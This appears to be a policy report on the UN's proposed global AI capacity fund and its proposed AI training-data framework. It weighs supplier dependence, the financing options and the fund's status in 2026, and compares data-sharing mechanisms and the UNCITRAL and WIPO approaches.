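Bradley McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University in Canada, made the main objection to this design in Tech Policy Press in July 2026. He argued that if large technology companies supply the fund's compute, models and training, countries will gain access to AI, but those companies will keep control of the systems it depends on. Building data centres locally would not necessarily solve the problem, because a domestic company could own the building and still rely on Nvidia's chips, cloud services from Amazon or Microsoft, and OpenAI's models.

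The farming adviser shows how this could happen. Suppose a cloud company donates two years of computing time, and the developers build the adviser with that company's software. When the donation ends, farmers still need answers every day. Moving to another supplier would mean rewriting and retesting the software, so the team may pay whatever the company charges. This is more likely because Guterres proposed a limited lifetime for the fund, which might have closed by then.

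Guterres's terms support McNeil's concern. Companies that offer discounts in exchange for access to new markets would reasonably expect some recipients to become customers, which gives the companies a reason to donate services that are hard to switch away from. This expectation doesn't make the offer dishonest, and the recipients may still benefit.

#### Does the Scientific Panel endorse the fund?

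In its July 2026 report, the United Nations Scientific Panel wrote only that the fund may help, just after noting that developing AI may now take coalitions of countries or other major players. This is mildly favourable to the fund but not an endorsement. The Panel attributed the proposal to the Secretary-General, did not assess its design, and describes its own work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". McNeil overstated the Panel's position by calling the fund its "proposed response" to dependence.

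McNeil's main argument doesn't depend on who proposed the fund, so the correction does little to weaken it. The Panel also suggested giving local developers free computing credits and preferential access to companies' models over the internet, both of which can create the dependence that worries him. But the Panel expected wider access to compute to reduce dependence, and noted that it would open new markets for suppliers.

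Without a fund, many developers in poor countries would either rent from the same companies at full price or have no compute at all. Those who already rent would probably not become more dependent on them by paying less. The risk of dependence is greater for a ministry or university choosing its first system, because a free offer could determine which supplier it uses for years.

#### Open models

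Open-weight models avoid the risk that a supplier will withdraw access. In the Panel's comparison, users have no control over proprietary models and medium control over open-weight ones, which they can adapt but not reproduce. Users have more control if the developer also publishes components such as the training data.

A local AI system can perform at least as well as a foreign one. The Panel cites an AI health assistant in one national health app that reached 93% accuracy in deciding what care patients needed first, compared with 85% for a comparable foreign product. This is only one comparison on one task, and it does not show that using an open model caused the higher accuracy.

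Open models address the objection well for the model itself, but users still need chips, and they depend on the original developer for new versions unless they can build their own. Open models are also less safe in one respect, because anyone can remove their safeguards and the developer can't see or stop misuse. The fund's spending on safety tests would help careful developers, but it would not stop someone from deliberately misusing a model.

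#### Shared regional compute

Owning its computers would protect a regional centre from cloud companies' price rises, and is the best protection against a supplier withdrawing its service. The centre would still have to buy its chips from a few manufacturers and replace them as they became outdated. Other member countries could also become dependent on the host country, which might give its own researchers priority. An agreed share of computing time for each member country would reduce that risk.

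Pooling could achieve more among richer countries. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) examines cooperation among "bridge powers", a group that includes European countries but not the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. According to the paper, these countries' existing and planned compute would probably be enough to produce frontier models within a few years, but keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment. The paper also found that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or now work in, countries other than those two.

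The count of researchers includes people who left those countries long ago, and many may not want to return. More importantly, tier 0 countries have little compute to pool. The *Blueprint* therefore supports sharing among countries that already have substantial resources, but it doesn't show that a group of poor countries could do the same. A regional centre for them would depend on outside money at first and be more useful for adapting models than for competing with the largest companies.

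#### Buying together

The fund could also negotiate with suppliers on behalf of many countries. Neither the experts nor Guterres set out a plan for this, but the experts named Gavi, an alliance that helps poorer countries obtain vaccines, as one source of lessons for running the fund. As a joint buyer of compute, it could ask for lower prices and long notice before any service ends, and insist that users be able to move their data and models to another supplier.

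The fund's bargaining power would be limited. The Panel reports that the three largest companies hold over 60% of the world market for cloud services, and even $3 billion spread over several years would matter little to them. The fund might get better terms from smaller suppliers, and buying from them would also avoid giving the largest companies more business.

Morocco, for example, has worked with a smaller company, the French firm Mistral AI. Mistral and Morocco's digital ministry announced two tools in September 2026 that recognise Arabic dialects, including Moroccan Darija, according to Boechat. Morocco still relies on a foreign partner for the technology. How much this matters depends on the contract, especially on whether Morocco can run and change the tools without Mistral's consent.

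#### What the fund could require

Joint purchasing would get countries better prices and contracts, but not control over the technology. Combined with open models and regional computers, it could make them much less dependent on any single cloud company. They would still depend on the few companies that make advanced chips, and a fund of this size could not change that.

The fund could reduce the risk further by attaching conditions to what it accepts. For example, it could refuse donated computing time unless users can move their work elsewhere, and ask applicants to estimate the cost of moving before they start. The experts' plan to pay for interoperability tools would make such a rule easier to follow. Local data and test sets carry the least risk, as long as their creators keep the right to use them with any model.

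Running costs are harder to cover. The only regular income the experts suggested for the shared computers was a reasonable fee from users, which might not cover the full cost. Farmers who can't afford better seed are unlikely to pay for an AI adviser, so a ministry or another donor would have to take over the payments. The fund could ask for a written commitment to pay before it approves the first grant.

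## Who would pay for the fund, and has any money been raised?

As of December 2026, no government, company or foundation is known to have pledged money to the global AI fund. UN Secretary-General Guterres has set a target of $3 billion, and his July 2025 financing report lists several ways to raise it, all voluntary. Some would bring in new money, while others would bring future donations forward or have the countries the fund is meant to help pay part of the cost.

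Guterres expected governments and philanthropies to provide most of the core money through ordinary donations, the simplest method. If 30 governments shared the $3 billion equally over four years, each would pay $25 million a year. But Guterres acknowledged that governments were under growing fiscal pressure, and one that is cutting its aid programmes may be reluctant to join a new fund. He therefore added six less conventional options in the United Nations financing report.

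| Option | Who would bear the cost? | What would trigger payment? | Would the money go into the fund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technology transaction contribution** | Large technology platforms | Transactions on their services | Yes |
| **Digital-asset contribution** | Cryptocurrency exchanges and similar services | Trades and other transactions | Yes |
| **Co-financing with development banks** | Donors for the grant, the borrowing country for the loan | A bank's approval of a loan | No, the loan would add to the fund's grants |
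| **AI development bonds** | Donor governments, over many years | Binding pledges from donors, then the sale of bonds | Yes, or into a separate body |
| **Debt relief tied to AI** | Creditor governments | An agreement to cancel debt in return for spending on AI | No, the debtor country would spend it at home |
| **Blended public-private finance** | Donors and private investors | An investor's decision to back a local company | No, the money would go to companies |

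Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists only the first three as ways to fill the fund. Even co-financing would mostly add loans alongside the fund's grants, so the table has fewer sources of new money than it appears to.

### A small share of transactions

Under the first option, a group of large technology platforms would give the fund between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions". A platform that billed a customer $1,000 for cloud computing would donate between 10 and 50 cents. Guterres thought customers and shareholders would hardly notice such small amounts.

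To raise $3 billion, the fund would need $6 trillion of transactions at a rate of 0.05%, or $30 trillion at 0.01%. The larger figure is roughly the yearly output of the US economy. Guterres thought the fund could move a first group of countries up a tier in two to four years. Raising the money over four years would require the platforms to handle $1.5 trillion of transactions a year at the higher rate, or $7.5 trillion at the lower one.

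Whether they handle that much depends on which transactions count, and Guterres did not define them. If only a company's own sales count, a company with sales of $300 billion a year would give $150 million a year at the higher rate or $30 million at the lower one. Ten companies of that size could raise $3 billion in two years at the higher rate or ten years at the lower one, but very few companies are that large.

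The volume would be much greater if payments between customers also counted, but the contribution would then cost some companies far more than others. Suppose a payment company keeps $2 of every $1,000 that passes through its systems. At the higher rate it would give the fund 50 cents, a quarter of its income from the payment, so it would have a good reason to stay out. A software company that keeps most of what its customers pay would give up only a tiny share of its income at the same rate.

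In February 2026, Guterres argued in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* that the $3 billion target was less than 1% of the annual revenue of "a single tech company". He didn't name the company, but the claim is true only of those with revenue above $300 billion, such as Amazon and Apple. The comparison shows that the biggest companies could afford the fund, although $3 billion would be a larger share of their profit. Under his own proposal, however, a company with $300 billion of revenue would give at most $150 million a year, a twentieth of the target.

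Companies could also refuse to pay. The scheme is voluntary, so a technology company that left it would save money and face no penalty. Guterres drew on two schemes that work more like taxes. Universal service funds collect money from telecommunications companies to extend networks to places that would otherwise be unprofitable. Unitaid, a global health organisation, has received over $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets. In countries that have adopted the charge, such as France, airlines have to collect it, so no airline loses passengers to a rival that has opted out.

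The money could also arrive slowly, judging by Unitaid's income. Unitaid took in $2.5 billion over about 19 years, or roughly $130 million a year. At that pace, raising $3 billion would take about 23 years. Technology platforms could raise it faster because they handle so many transactions, but only if most of the largest ones joined.

Guterres suggested a similar contribution from cryptocurrency exchanges and other services that use blockchains (the shared digital ledgers behind cryptocurrencies). He gave no rate or estimate of the income. Trading tends to rise and fall with prices, so a fund that relied on it could run short in the middle of a project. The fund would also have to check where the money came from, and it could lose money if it held donations in a cryptocurrency whose price fell.

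He chose this industry because many blockchains, like AI, use a lot of computing power, but that gives the exchanges little reason to pay. They might join to improve their reputation, which would make careful checks even more important.

### Loans, bonds and debt relief

Development banks, such as the World Bank, lend to poorer countries for roads, power stations and other projects. In a co-financing arrangement, the fund would give a grant and a bank would add a loan. For example, the fund might give $10 million towards a regional computing centre and a bank might lend $30 million, so the project could be four times as large as the grant alone would allow.

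But the borrowing country has to repay the $30 million, usually with interest. Donors could announce a $40 million project after giving only a quarter of the money. AI hardware becomes outdated within a few years, so the country might still be repaying the loan after the centre has replaced its chips. Co-financing would suit buildings and power supplies better, since they last longer.

Guterres expected the fund's early work to make tier 0 countries more eligible for development finance. This implies that many of them could use little of that finance at first, when the fund would be most important to them.

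#### Bonds

AI development bonds would let the fund spend money before donors had paid it. Guterres took the idea from the International Finance Facility for Immunisation, which raises money for Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Its donor governments sign legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank, which manages the facility's money, uses these pledges to sell bonds to investors. Gavi receives the proceeds immediately, and the donors' later payments repay the bondholders.

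Issuing bonds would let the fund spend donors' pledges sooner, but would not add to them. If donors pledged $200 million a year for 15 years, a total of $3 billion, and investors wanted 4% interest, the fund could raise about $2.2 billion at the start. The remaining $800 million would go to investors as interest. For the fund to raise the full $3 billion at the start, donors would have to pay about $270 million a year, or roughly $4 billion in all. Fees would raise the cost a little further.

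This made sense for vaccines because a later dose cannot undo a disease a child has already caught. According to the United Nations financing report, the bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years and let it expand quickly.

The case for using bonds to fund AI is weaker. Guterres thought they would particularly suit data centres, which cost a lot up front and bring benefits over a long time. That description fits the building and its electricity connection, but most of the money goes on chips and other equipment with a short life. Donors could still be paying in 2040 for machines scrapped years earlier. Borrowing to train people or create data sets would be easier to justify, as long as the people stayed and somebody kept the data up to date.

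To borrow at low interest rates by issuing bonds, the fund would also first need binding pledges from rich governments, which are the hardest commitment for them to make. Expressions of interest would not be enough. A finance minister would have to commit future budgets to an organisation that has no track record and does not yet legally exist.

#### Debt relief

A creditor government could cancel part of a country's debt if the country agreed to invest an equal amount in AI. For example, if a country owes another government $50 million and repays $5 million a year, the creditor could cancel the debt and the country would spend the $5 million a year on training and data instead. It could spend much of this in its own currency, which is easier than finding dollars to repay a foreign lender.

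The exchange works well only if the country would otherwise have repaid the debt. If it was already missing payments, cancelling the debt frees little money, but the government must still spend the promised $5 million a year on AI. It might have to take that from schools or clinics. A deal that cancels more debt than it requires in new spending would reduce this risk.

Guterres suggested tying debt relief to milestones, such as building a minimum amount of compute, training a set number of AI professionals or writing a national strategy by a certain date. He did not say whether a country that missed a milestone would owe the debt again. He also wanted safeguards to keep countries' debts manageable, and he expected several creditors to negotiate together in some cases.

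Debt relief would also favour countries that owe money to a willing creditor, which are not always the ones with the least AI capacity. A tier 0 country whose main lenders refused to take part would get nothing, and the global fund would have no extra money to help it.

### Private investment in local companies

Guterres also wanted public money to attract private investors to local AI companies. Public funders usually do this by accepting more of the risk. If investors put $8 million into a group of start-ups and donors add $2 million, the donors could agree to bear the first $2 million of losses, so the investors would lose money only if losses exceeded that amount. Donors can support $10 million of investment with $2 million, but they may spend it on companies that would have found investors anyway.

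In a related idea, local banks would lend to AI projects, and an international body would bundle loans that borrowers were repaying on time into securities for investors. The banks would get their money back early and promise to make more such loans. This could increase lending in countries where banks have little experience of AI. However, a bank that expects to sell its loans has less reason to check borrowers carefully, so it should keep part of the risk.

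Neither arrangement suits the countries that the fund would serve first. Guterres wrote that such options would probably work only once a country had a basic level of AI capacity. Private investors need companies that can earn money, and tier 0 countries have few. If the fund put much of its money into blended finance, it would probably shift its spending towards tier 2 countries, where it could report more private investment for each dollar.

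### Paying for results

Tying grants to results could help raise money, because donors can see what they have paid for. Guterres's example was the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which ties its payments to targets agreed in advance and to proper use of the money.

For AI, the fund might pay a $10 million grant in three parts. It would pay $4 million at the start, because a poor country could not build anything while waiting for a reward. It would pay another $3 million when a computing centre is working and local researchers are using it, and the last $3 million when independent examiners confirm that 300 trainees can adapt and test a model.

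If the fund paid for each person who completed a course, organisers could shorten the course and enrol people who would never use the training. Paying for each chip installed would reward purchases even if the machines stood idle. The fund could instead pay for use of the centre or for trainees' performance in an independent test. These are harder to check, though, and a small country might have to spend a noticeable part of its grant on proving that it had met the target.

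Results also depend on things recipients do not control. A computing centre might miss its target because a drought cut the power from a hydroelectric dam. AI capacity also has no unit as clear as the number of people treated, which the Global Fund to fight AIDS can count. It would therefore be safer to tie only part of each grant to results, at least until the AI fund knew which targets worked.

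### What earlier funds have raised

International donors have paid for a health fund much larger than the proposed AI fund. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has spent more than $65 billion since 2002 and worked in over 100 countries. Its average spending of about $2.8 billion a year is close to the entire $3 billion target for the AI fund. The spending total does not show whether donors gave as much as the organisation asked for in each fundraising round.

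The UN's own Digital Cooperation Fund is a much less encouraging precedent. The UN launched it in 2023 to support work on AI governance, public digital systems, open-source software and related subjects. According to the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), total commitments had reached $8.6 million by March 2026. The global AI fund would need about 350 times as much.

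This comparison is a little unfair, because the Digital Cooperation Fund pays for coordination and small projects, not computing centres, and nothing suggests that it sought billions. But its donors include several that the AI fund would probably approach, such as Germany, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the Gates Foundation. The Digital Cooperation Fund's managers are asking for $4 million in 2026 to expand a single project on public digital systems, which is nearly half of what the whole fund had raised by March.

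The UN is already asking donors to pay for other parts of its AI work. The Digital Cooperation Fund is seeking contributions for the Scientific Panel and for travel by people from developing countries to the Global Dialogue. These sums are small compared with $3 billion, but a foreign ministry with a modest AI budget could contribute to this work and feel it had done its part.

The health funds and the digital one differ partly in how they get their money. Gavi's bonds are backed by pledges that governments cannot easily abandon after an election. Unitaid's charge on airline tickets brings in money without a new appeal to donors. The Digital Cooperation Fund depends on separate voluntary commitments.

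The Global Fund to fight AIDS also relies heavily on voluntary pledges from governments, so compulsory payments cannot be the whole explanation. It has the advantage that donors know medicine keeps people with HIV alive and can estimate how many more people a larger donation would reach. A donation to the AI fund would have a less certain benefit, such as a university being able to adapt a language model. An estimate of what $3 billion would achieve would give donors a better reason to contribute than a comparison with a technology company's revenue.

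The health funds also started with goods that were known to work, whereas the AI fund would have to pay partly for experiments, some of which would fail. A smaller first round in a few countries could produce the evidence that larger donors want. It would help fewer people at first, but $100 million for three countries would be much easier to raise than $3 billion. Each country would get about $33 million, roughly its share if all 92 vulnerable states split the full $3 billion equally.

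### A platform that holds no money

Guterres also proposed a coordination platform for organisations that already finance AI in poorer countries. Donors would agree on common goals and try to avoid paying for the same thing twice, but they would keep control of their own spending. The platform would not hold or distribute money.

He suggested that major donors meet every quarter to share their planned investments. The platform would keep a list of projects ready for funding, with help from interested governments. If two foundations planned to collect speech recordings in the same East African language, they could combine their budgets, or one could move to a neighbouring language that nobody had covered. Donors could also use the same measures of success and publish a yearly review of what had worked.

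This would cost far less than the fund, and donors could start it without waiting for $3 billion. Guterres reported growing interest among donors and saw foundations as likely partners. He also said that separate green and climate funds have caused problems by fragmenting their efforts. A small government may have to write a different application for every donor and report to each in a different format. A shared form would save officials time even if it brought no new money.

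The platform could not fill the funding gaps it helped identify. If every donor preferred Kenya and India to Chad, they would see this at the quarterly meetings, but none would have to change its plans. Foundations and companies may also be unwilling to reveal projects early, especially when they compete for influence or publicity. The fund would give neglected countries money of their own to apply for. But the platform may be more useful than the fund to donors who already have large AI programmes.

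The Gates Foundation, one such donor, pledged $1 billion in September 2026 to improve access to AI, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026). This equals the low end of Guterres's range for the fund's initial money. There is no sign that any of it will go through the UN fund, so it does not count as a pledge to the fund. But it shows that a large donor can support the same general aim without the fund, which may make the fund harder to finance but coordination more valuable.

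### The position in December 2026

No known General Assembly resolution creates the fund, and no organisation is known to have agreed to host it. The Assembly's only clear decision on the subject is its request in the Global Digital Compact for voluntary financing options. The UN page that tracks this request, *Objective 5.9*, lists only one milestone, the submission of Guterres's financing report, which the UN has marked as completed. The page lists no milestone for setting up a fund or collecting money.

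The General Assembly had asked only for financing options and had not endorsed the fund itself. Guterres made this mandate sound stronger than it was in his February speech, when he said he was calling for the fund "encouraged by the General Assembly". In the same speech he set the target at $3 billion, the top of his earlier range of $1 billion to $3 billion.

Supporters were still asking for progress in 2026. In a May submission to the Global Dialogue, CCG and GNI (2026), a research centre in Delhi and an international digital rights group, urged participants to take the fund forward and find suitable ways to finance it. At the Dialogue in July, the *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) from the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, called for "the establishment of the proposed Global Fund on AI", which confirms that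 the fund did not yet exist.

At the same meeting, Guterres promised to "shortly submit" recommendations for the fund to the General Assembly and asked governments to support the fund (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He described public investment in AI capacity for developing countries as a "rounding error" beside private investment in AI infrastructure, which had approached half a trillion dollars the year before. The fund's $3 billion would be about 0.6% of that private investment.

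It is unclear whether he has since submitted the recommendations or whether the Assembly has acted on them. The recommendations could settle the main practical questions, including who would hold the money, which his financing report left open. The choice of host would affect how quickly the fund could start. A UN trust fund office already has accounts and staff, but a separate organisation would need its own legal status, rules and employees before it could make a grant.

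The host's rules would also determine who could receive money. The Digital Cooperation Fund recently began letting outside organisations join its projects, but they must bring their own resources and cannot take part in its decisions. If the AI fund copied those rules, it could not pay a university directly, which is one of the problems the experts wanted a new fund to avoid.

The official account of the July meeting left the fund's prospects uncertain. In the abstract of their summary, published in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs described sustained investment as essential but did not name the fund. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* likewise mentions calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills. Governments can support such investment and still prefer to spend through their own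 aid agencies.

AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly in September, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The week before, Guterres had spent nearly half of his remarks to reporters on AI. Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026) focuses on safety and international cooperation in its account of those remarks and does not mention the fund. This is only one news report, but safety may make headlines more easily than a request for money. In November, another news report still described the fund as a proposal.

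Governments have responded more readily to Guterres's requests for help other than money. By July, more than 20 had nominated centres for the UN-supported network on AI capacity-building. A government can offer an existing centre and keep control of its budget, so a nomination is weak evidence that it would pay into a common fund.

Guterres's term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026. His successor will have to decide whether to keep the $3 billion target, start with a smaller sum or concentrate on the coordination platform. A binding pledge from even one large donor would help more than another endorsement, because other donors could then negotiate over an actual sum and set of rules.

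## What would the AI data framework do, and is WIPO its model?

The AI data framework would cost far less than the fund because it would consist mainly of documents. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI compared the framework to the work of UNCITRAL, which drafts model laws and contracts for international trade. The framework is not modelled on WIPO, which administers treaties on patents, copyright and related rights.

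No UN body is known to have started drafting the framework. A working group on data governance in general has met since May 2025, but it is not known to have published a final report by December 2026.

### Misused, unused and missing data

The experts worried about the misuse of data, such as training a model on private information without permission. They also worried about existing data that nobody uses and data that nobody has collected.

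AI is less useful to people who are missing from its data. Someone with no birth record or recorded payments may also be unable to claim government benefits or borrow money. The experts thought synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real data, could make up for only some of what is missing.

The UN's digital office, ODET (2026), gives an example from Malawi. Earlier emergency reporting systems were designed for people who could read, owned a smartphone and spoke a dominant language. Much of the rural population therefore never appeared in the data officials used to allocate resources. The Malawi Voice Data Commons now lets people call a free number from a basic phone, and speech recognition software turns their reports into text for local responders. Its developers had to collect thousands of voice recordings almost from scratch. A template for sharing data would not have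 helped them at that stage, though the proposed fund could have paid for the recordings.

Existing data can also be hard to get. At a consultation in Pretoria in April 2025, participants told ODET that data scientists could not obtain basic public information such as urban plans. They said officials published documents almost entirely as PDFs and routinely refused requests for formats that computers can process easily. Participants also said officials regularly made people justify requests for information, which South African law does not allow. These are workshop accounts, not survey results, but they suggest that some obstacles are inside a country's own ministries, where an international framework would have little influence.

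To show how concentrated data is, the experts wrote that around half of the leading data sets in health care come from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America. They probably misread their source, Mozilla's Internet Health Report, which is about the condition of the internet rather than medicine. The matching figure there appears to cover data sets for testing AI in general, though it still supports their point about concentration.

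The experts called the market for training data a "wild west". Some developers take whatever they can find and don't disclose what they took, while others sign exclusive contracts that keep private data from their competitors. The experts wanted small companies to get good data and its creators to be paid. They thought this might be the most important condition for a flourishing AI economy, but they gave no evidence for ranking it above skills or compute.

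### Definitions and records of origin

Recommendation 6 begins with common definitions and principles for AI training data. To see why these might matter, suppose the health ministries of three neighbouring countries hold records of 2 million clinic visits by 500,000 children with fever. A start-up wants to use the records to train a model that helps nurses decide which children need to go to hospital.

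One ministry calls records anonymous once it has removed the names. Another uses the word only when nobody could reasonably work out who the patients were, and the third has no definition. The start-up could believe it had bought anonymous data from all three and still break the law in one of their jurisdictions. With an agreed definition, the ministries could at least see where their practices differ.

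The experts left most of the principles for later negotiations, but they named privacy, responsible care of other people's data, and interoperability, which here means being able to combine data from different systems. Interoperability takes continuous work. ODET describes a Brazilian institute that has spent two decades combining data on the Amazon's forests, rivers and land use. Much of its work has been reconciling different formats and keeping up when they change.

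The experts also wanted common standards for recording provenance, meaning where data came from and what people have done to it since. For the fever records, a provenance document would list the clinics and years, any changes to the data, the legal permission to use it and the permitted uses. If the model later failed to recognise dangerous illness in babies, an auditor could check whether the records included enough babies. If one clinic had shared its records unlawfully, the start-up would know which ones to remove.

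The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a network that promotes better use of data, adds that provenance records help distinguish faults in the data from faults in a model's design. They can also reveal synthetic data, which can make models worse when developers train one generation on the output of an earlier one.

A standard form cannot ensure the answers are true, and a developer who took data without permission has a reason to leave that out. The experts wanted accountability across borders but did not say who would inspect the records or what would happen to someone who falsified them. Provenance standards would therefore help honest developers most, unless governments or large customers made following the standards a condition of doing business.

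### Trusts, marketplaces and model agreements

The experts suggested data trusts, marketplaces for anonymised data and template agreements as ways to share training data. The ministries could use any of these to share the fever records.

#### Data trusts

In a data trust, trustees control access to data that belongs to many people or organisations. The owners set the terms and keep their legal rights. The three ministries might appoint doctors, patients' representatives and a lawyer as trustees. The terms could allow research on childhood fever but forbid any use by insurers. If the start-up applied, the trustees could let it train its model on a secure computer without taking a copy of the records. In return, they could ask for free use of the model in the three countries' public clinics.

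A trust lets patients act as a group. Few parents could assess a request from an AI company, and the start-up could not negotiate with 500,000 families. Group decisions also suit communities that hold knowledge in common. Participants in Pretoria stressed that many African communities do. ODET concluded that relying only on individual consent either excludes such knowledge or lets outsiders take it without the community's agreement.

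But someone has to pay for the trustees, legal advice and secure computers for as long as the trust lasts. ODET examined several data commons, which are shared collections that people manage under agreed rules. In every case, the decisive risk was the move from a grant-funded pilot to a permanent service. Trusts also need a suitable legal basis. They come from English law, and many countries have no close equivalent, so one template would not work everywhere.

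#### Marketplaces for anonymised data

In a marketplace, owners would offer anonymised data sets to AI developers under common rules. The ministries could list the fever records, describe their quality and set a price. The start-up would find the records more easily, and the ministries would earn some money.

The income would probably be too small to pay patients individually. If the start-up paid $100,000, each child's family would get 20 cents before costs, so the money would be better spent on improving record-keeping in clinics. A marketplace could also attract richer buyers. If a large company offered $5 million for exclusive access, a ministry short of money might accept, and the start-up would get no data. The experts wanted "well-governed" marketplaces but proposed no limit on exclusive sales.

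Data sellers can favour local developers. A South African speech data set, for example, is free for African researchers, while other users pay a fee that helps fund more local data. ODET recommends looking more closely at such licences because they settle payment when someone first gets access. Once a developer has combined the recordings with many other data sets, it is difficult to work out how much they contributed to the finished product.

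#### Model agreements

A model agreement is a template contract that the parties can adapt. One for the fever records could forbid attempts to identify patients, set a date for deleting the data and name the court that would hear any dispute. Using the same template could spare the start-up from negotiating three different contracts and obeying three sets of conditions, and let the ministries concentrate on points that differ, such as the price.

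The experts also suggested "techno-legal protocols", which would combine legal terms with software that helps enforce them. If a contract allowed access for 12 months, the secure computer could end that access automatically on the last day. But software could not easily detect whether the start-up later sold its model to an insurer.

Model agreements look like the easiest of these mechanisms to introduce, because they need no new institution and trusts and marketplaces would use contracts anyway. The experts expected negotiators to produce such arrangements one by one and attach them to a framework of principles, so they could finish a contract for health data without waiting for one on music or news.

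They also acknowledged that few earlier proposals for sharing data more widely had produced results. They took this as a reason for a global effort, but it may also mean that many data owners see little benefit in sharing. A better contract would make sharing easier, but it wouldn't give a reluctant owner a reason to share.

### UNCITRAL or WIPO?

The experts listed WIPO, the OECD and the World Trade Organization as bodies that could support a process started elsewhere, for example at UNCITRAL. They noted that WIPO was already considering copyright and the protection of indigenous knowledge, but they did not propose an equivalent body for data.

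UNCITRAL is best known in digital trade for its 1996 model law on electronic commerce, which helps prevent courts from rejecting a contract simply because it is electronic. Dozens of countries have drawn on it for their own laws. Governments are not obliged to adopt the text, and they can change it if they do.

WIPO works mostly through treaties, which bind the governments that join them. It also runs registration systems. For example, an inventor can start seeking patents in more than 150 countries with one international application.

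| Question | UNCITRAL's usual approach | WIPO's usual approach |
|---|---|---|
| **What does it produce?** | Model laws, guides and contract terms | Treaties and international registration systems |
| **Who has to follow the rules?** | People in countries that adopt a model law, and parties that sign a contract | Governments that join a treaty |
| **How does it deal with rights?** | It leaves most of them to national law | Its members agree on minimum rights or common procedures |
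| **What could this approach offer the health ministries?** | A contract for sharing the fever records | Internationally recognised rights over the records, and a register |

The difference is one of emphasis, since UNCITRAL has also drafted treaties and WIPO's members sometimes consider non-binding texts. For example, the Centre on Knowledge Governance's *WIPO General Assembly Provides More Insight Into Way Forward on L&Es* reports that richer countries became more willing to discuss non-binding instruments after years of deadlock over exceptions to copyright.

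UNCITRAL's approach is also faster. WIPO's members began discussing a treaty on broadcasting in the late 1990s and were still working on a draft more than 25 years later. They adopted a treaty on genetic resources in May 2024, also after more than two decades of work. It requires patent applicants to disclose where they got any genetic resources on which they based an invention. WIPO's approach can therefore produce a binding rule on provenance, similar to what the experts wanted for training data, but AI could change greatly while governments negotiate one.

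By 2025, governments in UNCITRAL's working group on electronic commerce were drafting default rules for contracts to supply data. Such rules apply when a contract leaves something out, such as whether the buyer may pass the data on. They cover data contracts in general, so they could be a starting point for a model agreement on AI training data but would not replace one.

#### What would a WIPO-style body add?

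A body like WIPO could make some rules binding and keep an international register of data sets. The entry for the fever records would describe them and state their conditions of use, without revealing any patient's information. Developers would know where to look, and the ministries could show that they had published their conditions before anyone copied the data. WIPO gets most of its income from fees for its registration services, and a data body might also cover its costs this way if enough companies used the register.

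Governments would first have to agree on what right they were registering. A patent gives its owner defined rights over an invention for a limited time. Rights over health records are harder to define, because a ministry may hold records that clinics created, and patients have a right to privacy. A new property right could reduce sharing by letting large organisations charge for data that others now use freely. The European Union created a special right for makers of databases in 1996, but the European Commission's 2005 review found no proof that it had increased database production.

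The experts avoided this problem by ruling out new data rights. *Critical Concerns on Data Governance and Development*, by the Indian organisation IT for Change, argues instead for recognising collective rights in data, including rights to take part in decisions and share the benefits. A village could then have a claim even if no individual villager had one. The paper does not propose a WIPO-style body, but such a body would have more to administer if governments recognised collective rights.

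The new World Data Organisation in Beijing sounds like a WIPO for data but does not plan to make binding rules. According to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment January to March 2026* (2026), 200 participants from 40 countries attended its founding on 31 March 2026. It is a non-governmental association that intends to recommend standards, coordinate policies and provide training. Its founders had not published a charter or a list of founding members, so it is hard to judge how international or independent it will be.

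WIPO is concentrating on discussion and practical cooperation. In March 2026 it launched the AI Infrastructure Interchange, which examines the systems that intellectual property will need as AI develops. It is also setting up a Global Forum on IP and AI (WIPO, 2026). The forum will replace a series of meetings that drew nearly 20,000 participants from 174 countries over five years. One session in that series covered how data fits into the intellectual property system. Neither initiative is a treaty or a register for training data.

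### Could a voluntary framework protect people?

The experts did not want the framework to create new rights over data or prescribe how existing rights apply internationally. National and regional privacy laws would stay in force, and the results need not become binding law. These limits make agreement easier but leave several difficulties unsolved.

#### Identifying people in anonymised data

Removing names does not make health records anonymous. Suppose the fever records still show each child's date of birth, sex and home district. In a district with 5,000 children under 15, roughly six in ten would be the only child with that combination, if births were spread evenly. A neighbour who knew such a child's date of birth could find the child's record, including any sensitive test results.

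Giving only the year of birth would leave about 170 children for each combination in the district. But a fever is often more dangerous in a baby a few weeks old than in one aged 11 months, so the change would make the model less useful to nurses. A common definition of "anonymised" could guide the ministries, but they would still have to choose between privacy and accuracy.

The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data also warns that models trained on de-identified data can still identify people. Removing information from a trained model can be difficult or impossible. A family that withdrew its permission could get its child's record deleted from the trust, but the start-up's model might still contain traces of it.

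A trust with a secure computer is safer than a marketplace that sells copies, because the trustees can see what users do and stop them. The Malawi project's managers reduce the risk in another way, by keeping recordings for training separate from emergency reports, which they usually delete after use. The experts mentioned privacy protection as a principle but did not say which of these safeguards the framework should require.

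#### Conflicting laws

A model agreement cannot permit what national law forbids. India's 2023 data protection law does not cover publicly available personal data, while the European Union's law generally does. A developer could therefore train on a patient's public post about an illness more easily in India than in the EU. If the ministries adopted the strictest rules that applied to any of them, their contract would be safer but might exclude useful data.

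Copyright raises a similar problem. If the start-up also wanted to train on medical textbooks, Japanese law would give it broad permission to copy them, while in the European Union a publisher can generally refuse this use. A shared provenance record could show where each textbook came from and what its publisher allowed, but not which country's law should apply.

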